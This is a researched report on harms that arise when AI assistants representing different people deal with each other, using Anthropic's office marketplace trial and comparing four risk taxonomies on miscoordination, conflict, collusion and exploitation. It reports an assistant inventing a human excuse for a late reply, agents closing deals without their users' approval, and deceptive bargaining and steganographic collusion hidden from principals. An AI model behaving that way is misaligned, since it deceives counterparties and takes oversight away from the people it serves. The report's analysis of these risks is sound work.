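# Harms from interactions between AI assistants that represent different users

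## What happens when two people's assistants deal with each other

An AI assistant is a system that plans and carries out actions for a user, in line with what that user expects. Several companies now sell assistants that book tables, phone customer-service lines, shop and answer mail, and they sometimes deal with another person's assistant while doing so. One example is the sale of a second-hand bicycle in a trial described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). For one week in December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, let copies of Claude trade the belongings of 69 employees at its San Francisco office.

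Before the sale, Claude interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they would sell and for how much, what they would like to buy, and how their assistant should behave. The answers became that assistant's standing instructions. One participant, Celine, had a folding bicycle about ten years old. Another, Rowan, wanted any kind of bicycle and had asked for an assistant that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The market ran in Slack, an office chat program, where software gave the assistants turns in random order. Rowan's assistant posted a wanted notice with a limit of $100. Celine's assistant offered the folding bicycle for around $75 and admitted that it needed some repair. Rowan's assistant pointed to the tyres and the latch and proposed to "meet in the middle" at $55, although it had made no earlier bid. Celine's assistant suggested $65, halfway between the two figures,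 and Rowan's accepted.

Once the market opened, the assistants did not consult Celine, Rowan or any other user. They haggled, drew up the deals and confirmed them without seeking approval. The users then met to swap the goods, and Anthropic gave each participant a gift card worth $100, plus the value of what they had sold and minus the value of what they had bought. The swaps and payments applied to only one of four parallel runs of the market. Anthropic ran the other three for comparison and told participants at the end which one had been real. Anthropic notes in a footnote that the lack of human involvement does not reflect how it thinks companies should deploy such agents.

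### Assistants, principals and encounters

An assistant's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A principal who is a person is also called a user. In the bicycle sale, the principals were Celine and Rowan. An encounter is an interaction between assistants that have different principals. The sale was an encounter even though both assistants ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, because they acted for different people.

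When two people's assistants deal with each other, both can do exactly what their users asked and the result can still be bad for one user, for both, or for somebody outside the deal. With one assistant and one user, the only question is whether the assistant understood the request and carried it out. The Anthropic trial had failures of this simpler kind too. One participant's assistant bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. The seller's assistant had done nothing wrong, and a better interview with the buyer would probably have prevented the purchase.

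An encounter between two people's assistants also differs from a team of agents that share a principal. In a security test, Anthropic started 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine, and gave them all the same prompt to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. The agents coordinated on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which findings were valid and new. Such a team can still go wrong in many ways, but unlike Celine's and Rowan's assistants, it has someone with the authority to settle disputes. Its members also have one goal, and one principal can rewrite all their prompts at once.

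Inside a single company, it can be unclear whether two assistants represent different users. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that take part in Slack chats and schedule meetings. If two colleagues' agents agree on a meeting time, they represent different users to the extent that each acts for its own colleague, though the employer can overrule both.

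Many transactions involve an assistant on only one side. An ordinary fixed-price online checkout and a recorded phone menu don't plan or act flexibly on anyone's behalf, so an assistant that uses them is not dealing with another assistant.

### Four settings, and who is on the other side

Large retailers have taken delegated negotiation furthest. Procurement Magazine (2026) reported in July that Walmart uses agents from Pactum, a maker of negotiation software, to discuss payment terms and price discounts with its suppliers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, describe this as "tail-spend" work, meaning the many small contracts that are not worth a human buyer's time, and count thousands of suppliers. An older Fox Business report, *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, repeats Pactum's claims of 2,000 simultaneous negotiations and an average saving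 of 3%, and adds that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human. Those suppliers were evidently people typing to the chatbot, so usually only Walmart had an assistant.

Consumers in the United States have also started using personal agents to negotiate their bills with customer-service departments, according to the French technology site Clubic. A column in The Business Times, *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, described how Muse, Meta's assistant, found a cheaper internet plan and then offered to phone the provider and ask for the retention team, the staff who give discounts to customers about to leave. The columnist feared an arms race between shoppers and businesses.

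Assistants mostly do their scheduling by telephone. Since November 2026, US subscribers to Muse's paid plans, which start at $20 a month, have been able to have the assistant call businesses to make reservations and appointments (Bell 2026, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*; Keverenge 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). According to Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*, the assistant identifies the business, finds the number, chooses which details to pass on, dials, works through the menu, waits on hold and speaks to whoever answers. Many businesses hang up on it. Google's Gemini makes similar calls. Grok Bot can also phone individuals who have consented, which Google is exploring for Gemini, and an assistant might soon be answering those private lines too. The best documented case of a booking with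 assistants on both sides is again from the Anthropic trial. One employee's assistant offered a free day out with her dog, another employee's assistant accepted after a long discussion, and the two employees went on the outing with the dog.

Shopping agents now pay for goods as well as search for them. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) lists changes made over a few weeks in November: OpenAI launched a ChatGPT wallet that takes agents through retailers' checkouts, Google extended its agent checkout to Canada, and Walmart let customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. Amazon, by contrast, blocked Muse from its site. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) found retailers split on how much access to give outside agents. Second-hand sales are more like the bicycle sale. Liang and Xu note that a tool called FishBargain haggles for individual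 sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese resale marketplace. If a buyer there also sent an assistant, the two assistants would deal with each other without anyone having arranged it.

Mail and chat are the hardest setting to observe. Bell reported that Muse can have its own email address, and according to a summary by Inc. Russia, non-technical staff at Anthropic have personal agents that watch their mail and calendars and compile to-do lists from their messages. Correspondence rarely reveals whether a person or an assistant wrote it, and assistants sometimes make it harder to tell. While arranging the day with the dog, one assistant made up an excuse for its slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model slipped into the role of a person chatting online.

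### How common encounters are

Shopping is the only one of the four settings with usable counts. On Black Friday 2026, agents placed orders at 55% of the retailers that the fraud-prevention firm Accertify studied but accounted for well under 1% of purchases, according to Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. Forter, another fraud-prevention firm, saw 115 times as many agent orders over the Thanksgiving weekend as a year earlier. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) cites a similar hundredfold rise in agent traffic reported by the security company Cheq. Increases that large are compatible with such a small share only if agent use started close to zero, and both Forter and Cheq sell services to worried retailers.

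It looks as if shoppers relied on agents relatively less on Black Friday than on the previous Friday. Spending by agents through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, rose 95% between the two days. Over the same period, Adobe's figures for all US online retail more than tripled, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion, though the two sources cover different populations. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) projects that "AI-driven commerce" will make up roughly 3% of US e-commerce in 2026, but the term may well cover more than orders placed by agents.

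We can learn little from surveys about how willing people are to let AI agents buy things for them. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* found that 6% of consumers would let an agent make a purchase on its own. In a survey by the identity-management company Okta, cited by Digiday, 31% said they were very or rather likely to let an agent complete a purchase they hadn't reviewed. A fivefold gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that most respondents have no settled view.

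These figures count assistants that deal with shops, usually through web pages, and not assistants that deal with each other. Real goods have changed hands between different users' assistants mainly in small trials. The bicycle market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a follow-up in which employees at six offices swapped books. Most of the remaining evidence comes from simulations without goods. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, and they cite an international competition with more than 180,000. Commercial products for buying, calling and negotiating with suppliers therefore have an assistant on one side. Assistants on both sides are still mostly found in trials, apart from any unrecorded meetings already taking place on resale sites and in inboxes.

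### How assistants reach each other

Most contact runs over channels built for people. An assistant that needs a price or a stock level fetches the seller's web page while the user waits. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Are Starting To Buy* (2026), which relies on a marketing vendor's data, reports that when a site turns the request away, for instance with a "too many requests" error, the shopper gets a refusal or out-of-date information. Two assistants can also talk in plain language by chat, email or phone. The bicycle market had no negotiation protocol. Any assistant that can write can take part this way, but a chat message doesn't prove who sent it, what the sender's user authorised, or whether "deal" is binding.

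Protocols fill some of these gaps. A protocol is a published format that lets programs from different makers exchange requests without custom work for each pair. The best-known protocol for communication is Agent2Agent, which Google released in 2025. An assistant publishes a machine-readable "agent card" that lists what it can do and where to reach it. Another assistant reads the card, sends a task, and receives progress messages and a result. The protocol standardizes how the assistants exchange messages but leaves the two parties to decide how they bargain.

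Payment protocols do a narrower job. Google's new checkout runs on UCP (Universal Commerce Protocol), which gives agents and shops a common format for orders. Another protocol, x402, is named after the web's long-unused status code for "payment required". When an assistant sends a request, the server replies with a price, the assistant resends the request with a payment attached, and the server then delivers. Since July the crypto exchange Coinbase has let merchants use x402 to accept stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar, directly from agents, Coin-Turk reported. The data firm Allium counted 68.3 million agent payments on blockchains in the third quarter, worth $3.7 million in total. The average was about five cents, so few can have been for goods like a bicycle. Agents can also use ordinary cards. Stripe lets eligible US users of one shopping agent set a budget,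 and the wallet issues a single-use virtual card for each purchase.

There is no standard yet for how assistants should behave once connected. Anthropic has consulted law firms about "negotiating norms" for its agents, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which cites the Financial Times. One idea under consideration is a digitally signed document that states the user's instructions and would serve as both consent and identification. Clubic reported that France's competition authority called in July for open standards so that no dominant company sets the rules alone.

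### The few ideas from bargaining theory

Some terms from economics make it easier to sort the harms between assistants. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to one party, by that party's own measure. Celine and Rowan were in a mixed-motive situation, meaning that their interests partly agreed and partly clashed. Both preferred a sale of the bicycle to no sale, but she gained from a higher price and he from a lower one.

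Each had a walk-away price, the worst price a buyer or seller would accept before refusing the deal. Take Rowan's stated limit of $100 as his, and suppose that Celine would have refused anything under $35. The gap between the two, $65, is the surplus, which a deal divides between them. If *b* is the buyer's walk-away price, *s* the seller's and *p* the price they agree on, then

buyer's payoff = *b* − *p*, seller's payoff = *p* − *s*, and the sum = *b* − *s*.

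The price does not affect the buyer and seller's combined gain, only how they split it. When the bicycle sold for $65, Rowan gained $35 and Celine $30. In another run of the same market, a weaker model acting for Celine sold it to Rowan for $38, which on these assumptions leaves her $3 and him $62, the same combined gain of $65. Rowan's assistant had published his limit in its opening notice, which is very useful information for a seller's assistant.

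Assistants sometimes agree to a deal beyond one party's walk-away price, which leaves that party worse off than no deal. In Liang and Xu's study of simulated supply contracts, the least capable group of models agreed to terms that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. A sale at any price from $35 to $100 is Pareto-efficient, even at $38, so calling an outcome efficient doesn't mean it is fair. Failing to sell is not efficient, because both parties would have preferred a sale.

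An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose Celine's assistant will sell for no less than $65 and Rowan's will pay no more than $65. This is an equilibrium because neither assistant can improve its user's payoff by changing its strategy alone, and the same is true if both hold to $50 or $90. But it is also an equilibrium if her assistant insists on $100 and his on $35, because either one would have to give up its user's entire gain to get a sale. An equilibrium can therefore be wasteful and still persist, even though neither side has made a mistake.

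Liang and Xu calculated the equilibrium for bargaining between fully rational parties when the buyer knows the demand for a product and the seller does not, then compared nine language models with it. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and, ignoring delay, captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. When Liang and Xu assigned a cost to each extra round, the delay used up between 21% and 34% of the largest possible surplus, depending on how patient the parties were. They chose this cost as a stress test, so the percentages show how much slow bargaining could waste. Real losses between assistants that answer within seconds may be far smaller.

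## How the main risk taxonomies treat these harms

The chapter on cooperation by Hughes, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, centrally claims that assistants can each serve their own user faithfully and still leave those users worse off than they needed to be. A wasteful bargain between two sides can persist even though neither has made a mistake, and the same can happen across a whole population of users. Hughes and colleagues call this the cooperative AI problem. They argue that it would remain even if researchers solved the alignment problem, the focus of most AI safety work, which is whether one system does what one person wants.

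Their main example of such a trap is the collective action problem, where the group does best if everyone cooperates but each person gains by leaving it to the others. Suppose ten households can watch the neighbourhood fireworks from the street without a ticket, and each $10 ticket pays for enough extra fireworks to give every household $3 worth of enjoyment. If all ten buy, each comes out $20 ahead (10 × $3 − $10). A household that watches for free while the other nine pay comes out $27 ahead. Not paying leaves a household $7 better off whatever the neighbours do, so ten assistants that each look for the best deal for their own user will all advise against the ticket, and there will be no fireworks.

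### Five areas of concern about assistants

Hughes and colleagues sort the subject into five areas, which they don't claim are exhaustive. Under *equality and inequality* they mostly discuss who gets an assistant. Richer people can pay for better access, and poor networks or a lack of nearby data centres can hold back whole regions. They add that if people with assistants find it easier to schedule meetings with one another, they may start to favour each other and drift away from people without one. They also cite evidence that lower-skilled workers may gain the most from AI where access is broad.

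*Commitment* is the area most relevant to encounters. An agent makes a credible commitment when others believe that it will not back down. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. Hughes and colleagues expect that assistants that "commit the fastest and the hardest" will serve their users best, which could start an arms race between providers. When one assistant commits, the other user has fewer options, which the chapter treats as a form of coercion. This matters little when two friends are choosing a restaurant, but it is serious when two elected representatives are dividing public money. Commitment can also help people who distrust each other reach deals they would otherwise miss. Their assistants could make promises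 that the other side can verify, for instance by reading the program that will carry them out.

The discussion of *collective action problems* separates those a law can settle from those it can't. Developers can build a rule against shoplifting into every assistant if a regulator or an industry agreement penalises any provider that lets its product break the rule to give customers an edge. Nobody could write such a rule in advance for the fireworks example, because the right answer depends on what other people do and on local norms. People usually restrain themselves because they care about those norms and their reputation. Hughes and colleagues worry that an assistant gives many users a powerful way to pursue their own interests without that restraint. They point to software that buys up tickets for resale as an early case.

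Under *institutional responsibilities*, they argue that laboratory tests cannot show how a product will affect a society. They want its effects measured continuously after release, including those on people who don't use assistants, and they want regulators to be able to make a developer withdraw a version, as aviation authorities can order a recall.

Finally, *runaway processes* are feedback loops that speed themselves up, such as the automated selling in the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. Some are hard to reverse. A small worsening of conditions can end a group's cooperation, and restoring it may take a much larger improvement. Hughes and colleagues recommend circuit breakers, mechanisms that halt activity when it accelerates dangerously.

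None of the five areas covers price collusion, and none is devoted to when a person can stop a pending action, although the chapter does express serious misgivings about letting the two elected representatives leave the details of a budget to their assistants. Another chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, on privacy, covers what an assistant may tell someone else's assistant. It relies on "contextual integrity", the idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which a person shared it. By that standard, publishing Rowan's $100 limit in the bicycle sale could count as a privacy failure as well as a bargaining mistake.

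In their chapter on access, Bergman, Shelby and Gabriel assume that assistants benefit the people who have full access to them, and examine who is left out. Interactions between assistants complicate that assumption, because one person can lose out to another even when both have an assistant.

### Two questions and three failure modes

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers AI agents of every kind, from trading programs to military planners, and treats personal assistants as one case among many. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the work, which has 44 authors. Edward Hughes, the first author of the cooperation chapter, co-led its section on conflict, and Iason Gabriel advised on its ethics section. The two works therefore differ because of their aims, and hardly because of any rivalry between their authors.

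Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and how far their objectives agree. A failure is miscoordination if cooperation is desirable and the objectives are identical, conflict if cooperation is desirable and the objectives partly overlap, and collusion if cooperation is undesirable. They list no failure for the case in which cooperation would be desirable but the objectives are completely opposed. In that case, one party can gain only what the other loses, so they cannot both benefit from cooperating.

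**Miscoordination** arises when agents have "a mutual and clear objective" and still cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. Hammond and colleagues measure it by how far the agents fall short of the best achievable result. The agents' objectives must be identical, as when two team-mates win or lose a prize together, and not just symmetrical, as when two agents compete for a prize only one can win. Hammond and colleagues note that two people rarely agree that completely, so they expect miscoordination mostly among agents with a single principal. They also include agents with different principals whose goals are close enough, such as two self-driving cars that both need to avoid a collision.

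**Conflict** is any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that is not Pareto-efficient. This is much broader than the everyday meaning. It covers wars and lawsuits, but also an overfished lake, and two assistants that fail to agree on the price of a bicycle when a sale would have suited both users. One of the examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement accompanying the publication, defines conflict more briefly as "failure to cooperate due to differing goals". If the bicycle sale fell through because one assistant misread a message, that would be a conflict under the full definition, which depends only on the outcome, but it is doubtful under the short one, which requires differing goals to be the cause.

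The full definition also leaves out lopsided sales, because they are still efficient. By that definition, the run in which Celine's bicycle sold for $38 was no more a conflict than the run in which it sold for $65. Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion as instances of conflict, but these examples seem to go further than their definition. When a threat works and is never carried out, money moves from the victim to the person making the threat, and no alternative would be better for both of them unless making the threat itself took money or effort.

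**Collusion** is unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The word ordinarily means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, often in breach of a law, but Hammond and colleagues use it more broadly. They note that it is hard to ascribe an intention to collude to a simple trading algorithm, and that some collusion by AI may not be illegal yet. The line between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which they do not, may blur when agents communicate in ways very unlike ours. Hammond and colleagues also say that agents with identical objectives can collude if those objectives are harmful.

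Unlike conflict, collusion has no efficiency test, because the colluding parties are usually better off. Someone outside has to judge whether their cooperation is unwanted. In a market this is fairly clear, because customers pay more. It is harder to judge in other cases. If the assistants of twenty tenants agreed on the highest rent any of them would accept, the landlord would probably call it collusion, though the tenants would call it cooperation. Whether cooperation is unwanted depends on whose interests count, and the framework does not specify whose.

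### Seven risk factors and a scope rule

The three failure modes describe how an interaction ends. Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, the conditions that make a bad ending more likely whatever the agents' incentives are:

- *Information asymmetries*: one agent knows something relevant that the other doesn't. In a bargain it often has a reason to hide or misstate it, and even an honest agent may not be believed.
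- *Network effects*: agents pass errors along to one another, and many agents built on the same model can fail in the same way at the same time.
- *Selection pressures*: training, and the choices of developers and users, can favour undesirable traits, such as aggression in bargaining.
- *Destabilising dynamics*: agents that adapt to each other can fall into feedback loops, cycles or abrupt shifts.
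- *Commitment and trust*: deals fail when neither side can make a believable promise, but the same ability makes threats believable.
- *Emergent agency*: a group may acquire capabilities or goals that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues call this speculative, and it is the only factor for which they offer no case study.
- *Multi-agent security*: many agents can combine in an attack, and an attacker can go after a person's assistant to extract private information or make it act against its user.

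The factors overlap and can act in sequence. In an example from the report, an information asymmetry starts a conflict, destabilising dynamics escalate it, and a lack of trust prevents a settlement. Escalation is therefore not a separate failure mode. Hammond and colleagues classify a case study of escalation between simulated states as both conflict, because of the result, and destabilising dynamics, because of how the agents reached it.

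To keep their list manageable, Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that could arise "in essentially the same way" with a single AI system, and they stress that this is not a judgment of its importance. The largest omission is the alignment of individual systems. The rule also excludes the case of the assistant that bought a man a snowboard he already owned, since he could have ended up with it through an ordinary web shop.

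The rule also explains why the loss of human checkpoints has no heading of its own. An assistant that pays at a fixed-price checkout without asking its user removes a checkpoint just as completely as two assistants that close a deal between them. Hammond and colleagues cover only the part of the problem that depends on other agents. They observe that some commitments are believable only as long as no human can step in, which gives each side a reason to remove its own people from the process. They therefore list "keeping humans in the loop" as a direction for research under commitment and trust.

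The closing discussion of ethics in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* covers two more problems that are central to interactions between users' assistants. The first is *agentic inequality*, in which stronger or more numerous agents might persuade, out-negotiate or exploit weaker ones in ways that would be hard to regulate. In early 2025 the paper judged that AI capabilities were not much more unequally distributed than other internet subscriptions. It expected this to change with models that perform better when they use more computing power on an answer, because customers could then pay directly for better results. The second is *accountability diffusion*, in which several systems contribute to a decision and it becomes hard to tell which system or owner is responsible. The paper compares this to the bystander effect, in which each witness leaves it to the others to act.

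Their discussion of governance also covers liability. It may be unclear who is liable for even one agent's act if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or could reasonably have expected it. With several agents, a court would also have to divide the responsibility. Existing doctrines such as joint and several liability, under which each wrongdoer can be made to pay the full damages, might help.

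### A risk database and a government-commissioned framework

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* is the home page of a database that sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Subdomain 7.6, "Multi-agent risks", covers interactions that go wrong because of incentives, "which can lead to conflict or collusion", or because of the structure of the system, which can lead to cascading failures, selection pressures, security vulnerabilities and a lack of shared information and trust. The terms are close to those of Hammond and colleagues, but miscoordination is missing. The wording may explain this, since agents that want the same thing do not fail because of their incentives.

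Other harms between assistants are scattered across the database. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" is in a domain on how people interact with AI. Exploitation has no good match. The subdomain on fraud and manipulation covers people who set out to cheat, and a subdomain on the unfair distribution of benefits covers concentrated power in society at large, so neither fits a shopper who simply pays for a better negotiator very well.

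The MIT AI Risk Initiative also codes the cause of each risk by whether a human or an AI system brought it about, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The bicycle sale shows a limit of this coding for encounters between assistants. The initiative counts an outcome as intentional if it was expected from pursuing a goal. Rowan's assistant was seeking exactly the $38 price, so the outcome was intentional from Rowan's side but not from Celine's.

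*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) is a framework from Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The Australian government commissioned it without adopting it as policy. It follows the institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which warned that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The newer work extends further across organisational boundaries and sorts deployments into three tiers by how much common governance they have. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations send agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as an online marketplace. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority.

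For the federated tier, Reid and colleagues describe several failures that come from divergent interests. *Deceptive bargaining* includes claiming to have done work that wasn't done, building trust to betray it when the stakes are highest, and finding a flaw in the other agent and building a strategy around it. They say this last tactic is most viable when one agent is more capable or better informed, which is close to what this report calls exploitation. *Shared resource management failure* is the overuse of something that all the agents depend on. *Algorithmic collusion* can be explicit, tacit or steganographic. In steganographic collusion, agents hide signals in word choice, bid sizes or timing. *Destabilising dynamics* occur when many agents react to the same signal at once, as when a small price cut by one insurer sends a crowd of shopping assistants to it.

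According to Reid and colleagues, the "specification-execution gap" distinguishes these failures from traditional underhanded dealing. An agent works out its strategy while it is running, so it may bluff or collude without its principal ever asking for it or finding out.

They treat human oversight as one of four governance practices that come under strain, along with attribution (finding out who caused an outcome), authorisation and evaluation. However, they assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, and they do not directly analyse encounters between two consumers' assistants. They also do not revisit the problems of single agents, and instead refer readers to other guidance, including a top-ten list of risks in agentic applications from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security advice for software developers.

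### The five harms side by side

| Harm | Hughes and colleagues | Hammond and colleagues | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Gap: no area for agents with the same aim | Miscoordination (failure mode) | Gap; closest is "lack of shared information and trust" in 7.6 | Miscommunication, mentioned as a multi-agent failure |
| Escalation | Runaway processes; commitment | Conflict, with destabilising dynamics as a risk factor | Conflict and cascading failures in 7.6 | Destabilising dynamics |
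| Exploitation of the weaker assistant | Equality and inequality (access); commitment (coercion) | No failure mode; agentic inequality, under ethics | Gap; partial matches in 4.2 (fraud) and 6.1 (unfair distribution) | Deceptive bargaining |
| Price collusion | Gap | Collusion (failure mode) | Collusion in 7.6 | Algorithmic collusion |
| Loss of human checkpoints | Gap as an area; circuit breakers as a remedy | No failure mode; humans in the loop, under commitment and trust; accountability diffusion, under ethics | Loss of human agency and autonomy (5.2), outside the multi-agent category | Oversight, a governance practice under strain |

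Three of the four taxonomies have a category for price collusion. Hughes and colleagues do not, probably because they build on earlier research into cooperative AI, which mostly focused on getting machines to cooperate more. Hammond and colleagues say they depart from that research by also discussing cooperation that nobody outside the cooperating group wants. The taxonomies agree least about exploitation, which they variously treat as a question of access, an ethical implication or a bargaining tactic. The MIT database has no natural place for it.

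### Why they differ, and what each is good for

Hughes and colleagues write about the ethics of building AI assistants for a society in which many people have one, so they notice harms that no single interaction would reveal. For example, a person who keeps giving way to a friend's faster and firmer assistant may come to trust the friend less, without either of them realising that the assistants are the cause. Each booking would look fine on its own. But because the taxonomy is so broad, its five areas mix causes, remedies and effects, so two people could easily put the same incident in different areas.

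Hammond and colleagues classify interactions between agents with objectives, whoever their principals are. They write for researchers and pair each failure mode with open problems. Unlike the other taxonomies, theirs predicts which harms better technology will reduce. They expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion come from a tension between the agents' objectives and what would be good overall, so more capable agents may make them worse. A developer who mistakes a conflict for miscoordination may therefore wrongly expect a more capable model to fix it.

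The prediction depends on knowing the agents' objectives, which is easier in a game than in an everyday negotiation. It also overlooks unequal deals. Leaving out fairness is a reasonable choice for a research taxonomy, because efficiency can be defined for any pair of agents, while fairness requires a judgement about who deserves what. A fairness test could cause more disagreement than it resolved. But leaving it out makes the taxonomy less useful to a consumer authority, whose complaints will mostly come from people who got a bad price.

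The MIT AI Risk Initiative sorts published descriptions of risks into a common frame of reference for policymakers, auditors, companies and researchers. Someone who has met a harm but doesn't know what specialists call it can start there and follow the entries back to their sources. The short definition covering interacting agents is understandably loose, because it has to cover everything dozens of authors have written about them, so it would be a poor tool for deciding what went wrong in a particular sale.

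Reid and colleagues ask who is in a position to act, which may be the most useful question for a company or a regulator. For example, a seller whose pricing agent colludes makes more money, so it has little reason to look for the problem, even though its customers are harmed. Reid and colleagues conclude that a marketplace's shared rules must oblige every seller to monitor its agents, and that the marketplace should also watch for matching price moves itself. Neither Hughes and colleagues nor Hammond and colleagues explain who should do what in as much detail.

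Their tiers fit encounters imperfectly, though. Anthropic ran every assistant in its office market, so the bicycle sale would count as singular governance, the tier with the fewest conflicts of interest, although Celine and Rowan had opposing interests in the price. The tiers are based on who controls the agents, but the conflicts of interest in an encounter depend on whom the agents represent. Reid and colleagues touch on this when they note that coworkers' productivity agents may run into each other in a shared calendar or document.

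A log of incidents between assistants therefore needs more than one label per incident. It needs to record whether the parties jointly missed a better outcome and, separately, who gained at whose expense, including people outside the deal. If it recorded only the first, the $38 sale would look like a success.

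## Deciding whether a case is miscoordination, conflict or collusion

Five questions, answered in this order, are enough to label most incidents between assistants:

1. *Who are the principals?* Name the person or organisation behind each assistant. With a single principal there is no encounter, and that principal can settle the matter.
2. *Do the principals want the same outcome, or only similar ones?* Rank the possible outcomes for each principal separately. If the rankings match exactly and the principals still miss the best outcome, the failure is miscoordination.
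3. *Do the people whom the assistants' cooperation affects want it?* They may include customers or competitors who took no part. If they object, the cooperation may be collusion.
4. *Is the outcome Pareto-efficient?* Look for an alternative that would make one principal better off and no other worse off. If there is one and the rankings only partly agree, the failure is conflict.
5. *Who outside the encounter pays?* A deal can be efficient for the two principals and still cost a third person money, so this needs its own answer.

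Hammond and colleagues' decision tree covers only two of these questions, whether cooperation is wanted and how far the objectives agree. Those two are enough in a laboratory game, where the designer gives each agent its objective. With real users, someone first has to find out whose wishes count and what those wishes are.

Classifying a case helps in choosing a remedy. *Institutional AI* (2026), which proposes a governance framework for groups of AI agents, expects shared communication standards and better error handling to reduce miscoordination, but not conflict or collusion.

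### Rita and Robert try to have dinner

Hughes and colleagues open their discussion of cooperation with Rita and Robert, who plan to eat together tonight and have each asked an assistant to find a restaurant. Rita loves Japanese food and Robert prefers Italian. In one version of the story there are only two restaurants in town, one serving sushi and the other pizza. The situation follows a textbook game that Luce and Raiffa introduced in 1957. A common version gives each person 3 for meeting at their favourite place, 2 for meeting at the other and 0 for not meeting. Rita's payoff comes first in each cell:

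| | Robert's assistant books sushi | Robert's assistant books pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Rita's assistant books sushi | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Rita's assistant books pizza | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose the assistants cannot exchange messages, perhaps because of their users' privacy settings. Both booking sushi is an equilibrium, and so is both booking pizza, but neither assistant can tell which one the other expects. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that Rita's assistant books sushi. Robert's assistant then expects 2*p* from sushi and 3(1 − *p*) from pizza. It has no reason to prefer either restaurant only if the two are equal:

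2*p* = 3(1 − *p*), so *p* = 3/5

By the same reasoning, Robert's assistant books pizza with probability 3/5. The two users then meet over sushi with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25, and over pizza with probability 2/5 × 3/5 = 6/25. Together that makes 12/25, or 48%. Each user can expect

6/25 × 3 + 6/25 × 2 = 1.2

This is less than the 2 that either would get by giving way. In 36% of cases, each user sits alone in their own favourite restaurant. In another 16%, both assistants give way, and each user sits alone in the other's favourite.

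Rita and Robert's failure to have dinner together is a conflict, though it looks like miscoordination because both wanted to. Strictly defined, miscoordination requires identical preferences over outcomes, and they rank the two restaurants differently, so their situation is mixed-motive. The failure is a conflict because the outcome isn't Pareto-efficient, since eating alone is worse for both than either dinner together.

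Hammond and colleagues also allow a looser reading of miscoordination. They write that it can occur where there is "a substantial element of common interest" without identical objectives, and they mention avoiding it in mixed-motive settings when they discuss private information. But they also list the existence of several incompatible solutions among the causes of conflict, which describes the restaurant problem well. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term more loosely still. It discusses miscoordination under the heading of mixed motives, as a case of agents settling into stable behaviour that is worse than what they could have achieved together.

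The looser reading has some merit. If Rita and Robert had no preference about the food and valued either dinner at 2.5, assistants choosing at random with equal odds would bring them together 50% of the time. Their different tastes therefore lower the chance of meeting by only two percentage points, and most of the problem is that neither assistant knows what the other will do.

The difference in tastes matters more once the assistants can talk. With identical preferences, one agent can announce its choice and the rest will follow, because nobody has a reason to lie or deviate. Robert's assistant is still better off following an announcement by Rita's, since 2 is better than 0. But each user gains 1 if their own assistant makes the announcement, so both assistants have a reason to book first and leave the other to follow. Someone who had logged the missed dinner as miscoordination would probably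 not expect this. The strict label is therefore the safer default, except where the differences are tiny compared with the harm from failing to coordinate, as with two cars trying not to collide.

A technical fix can help here without changing the incentives, even though the case is a conflict on the strict definition. If the assistants share a coin toss and book sushi on heads and pizza on tails, the users always meet and each gets 2.5 on average. Once the coin has landed, neither assistant gains by ignoring it. The line that *Institutional AI* draws between the two kinds of problem is therefore too sharp for this case. The assistants might still disagree about whether the coin should be fair.

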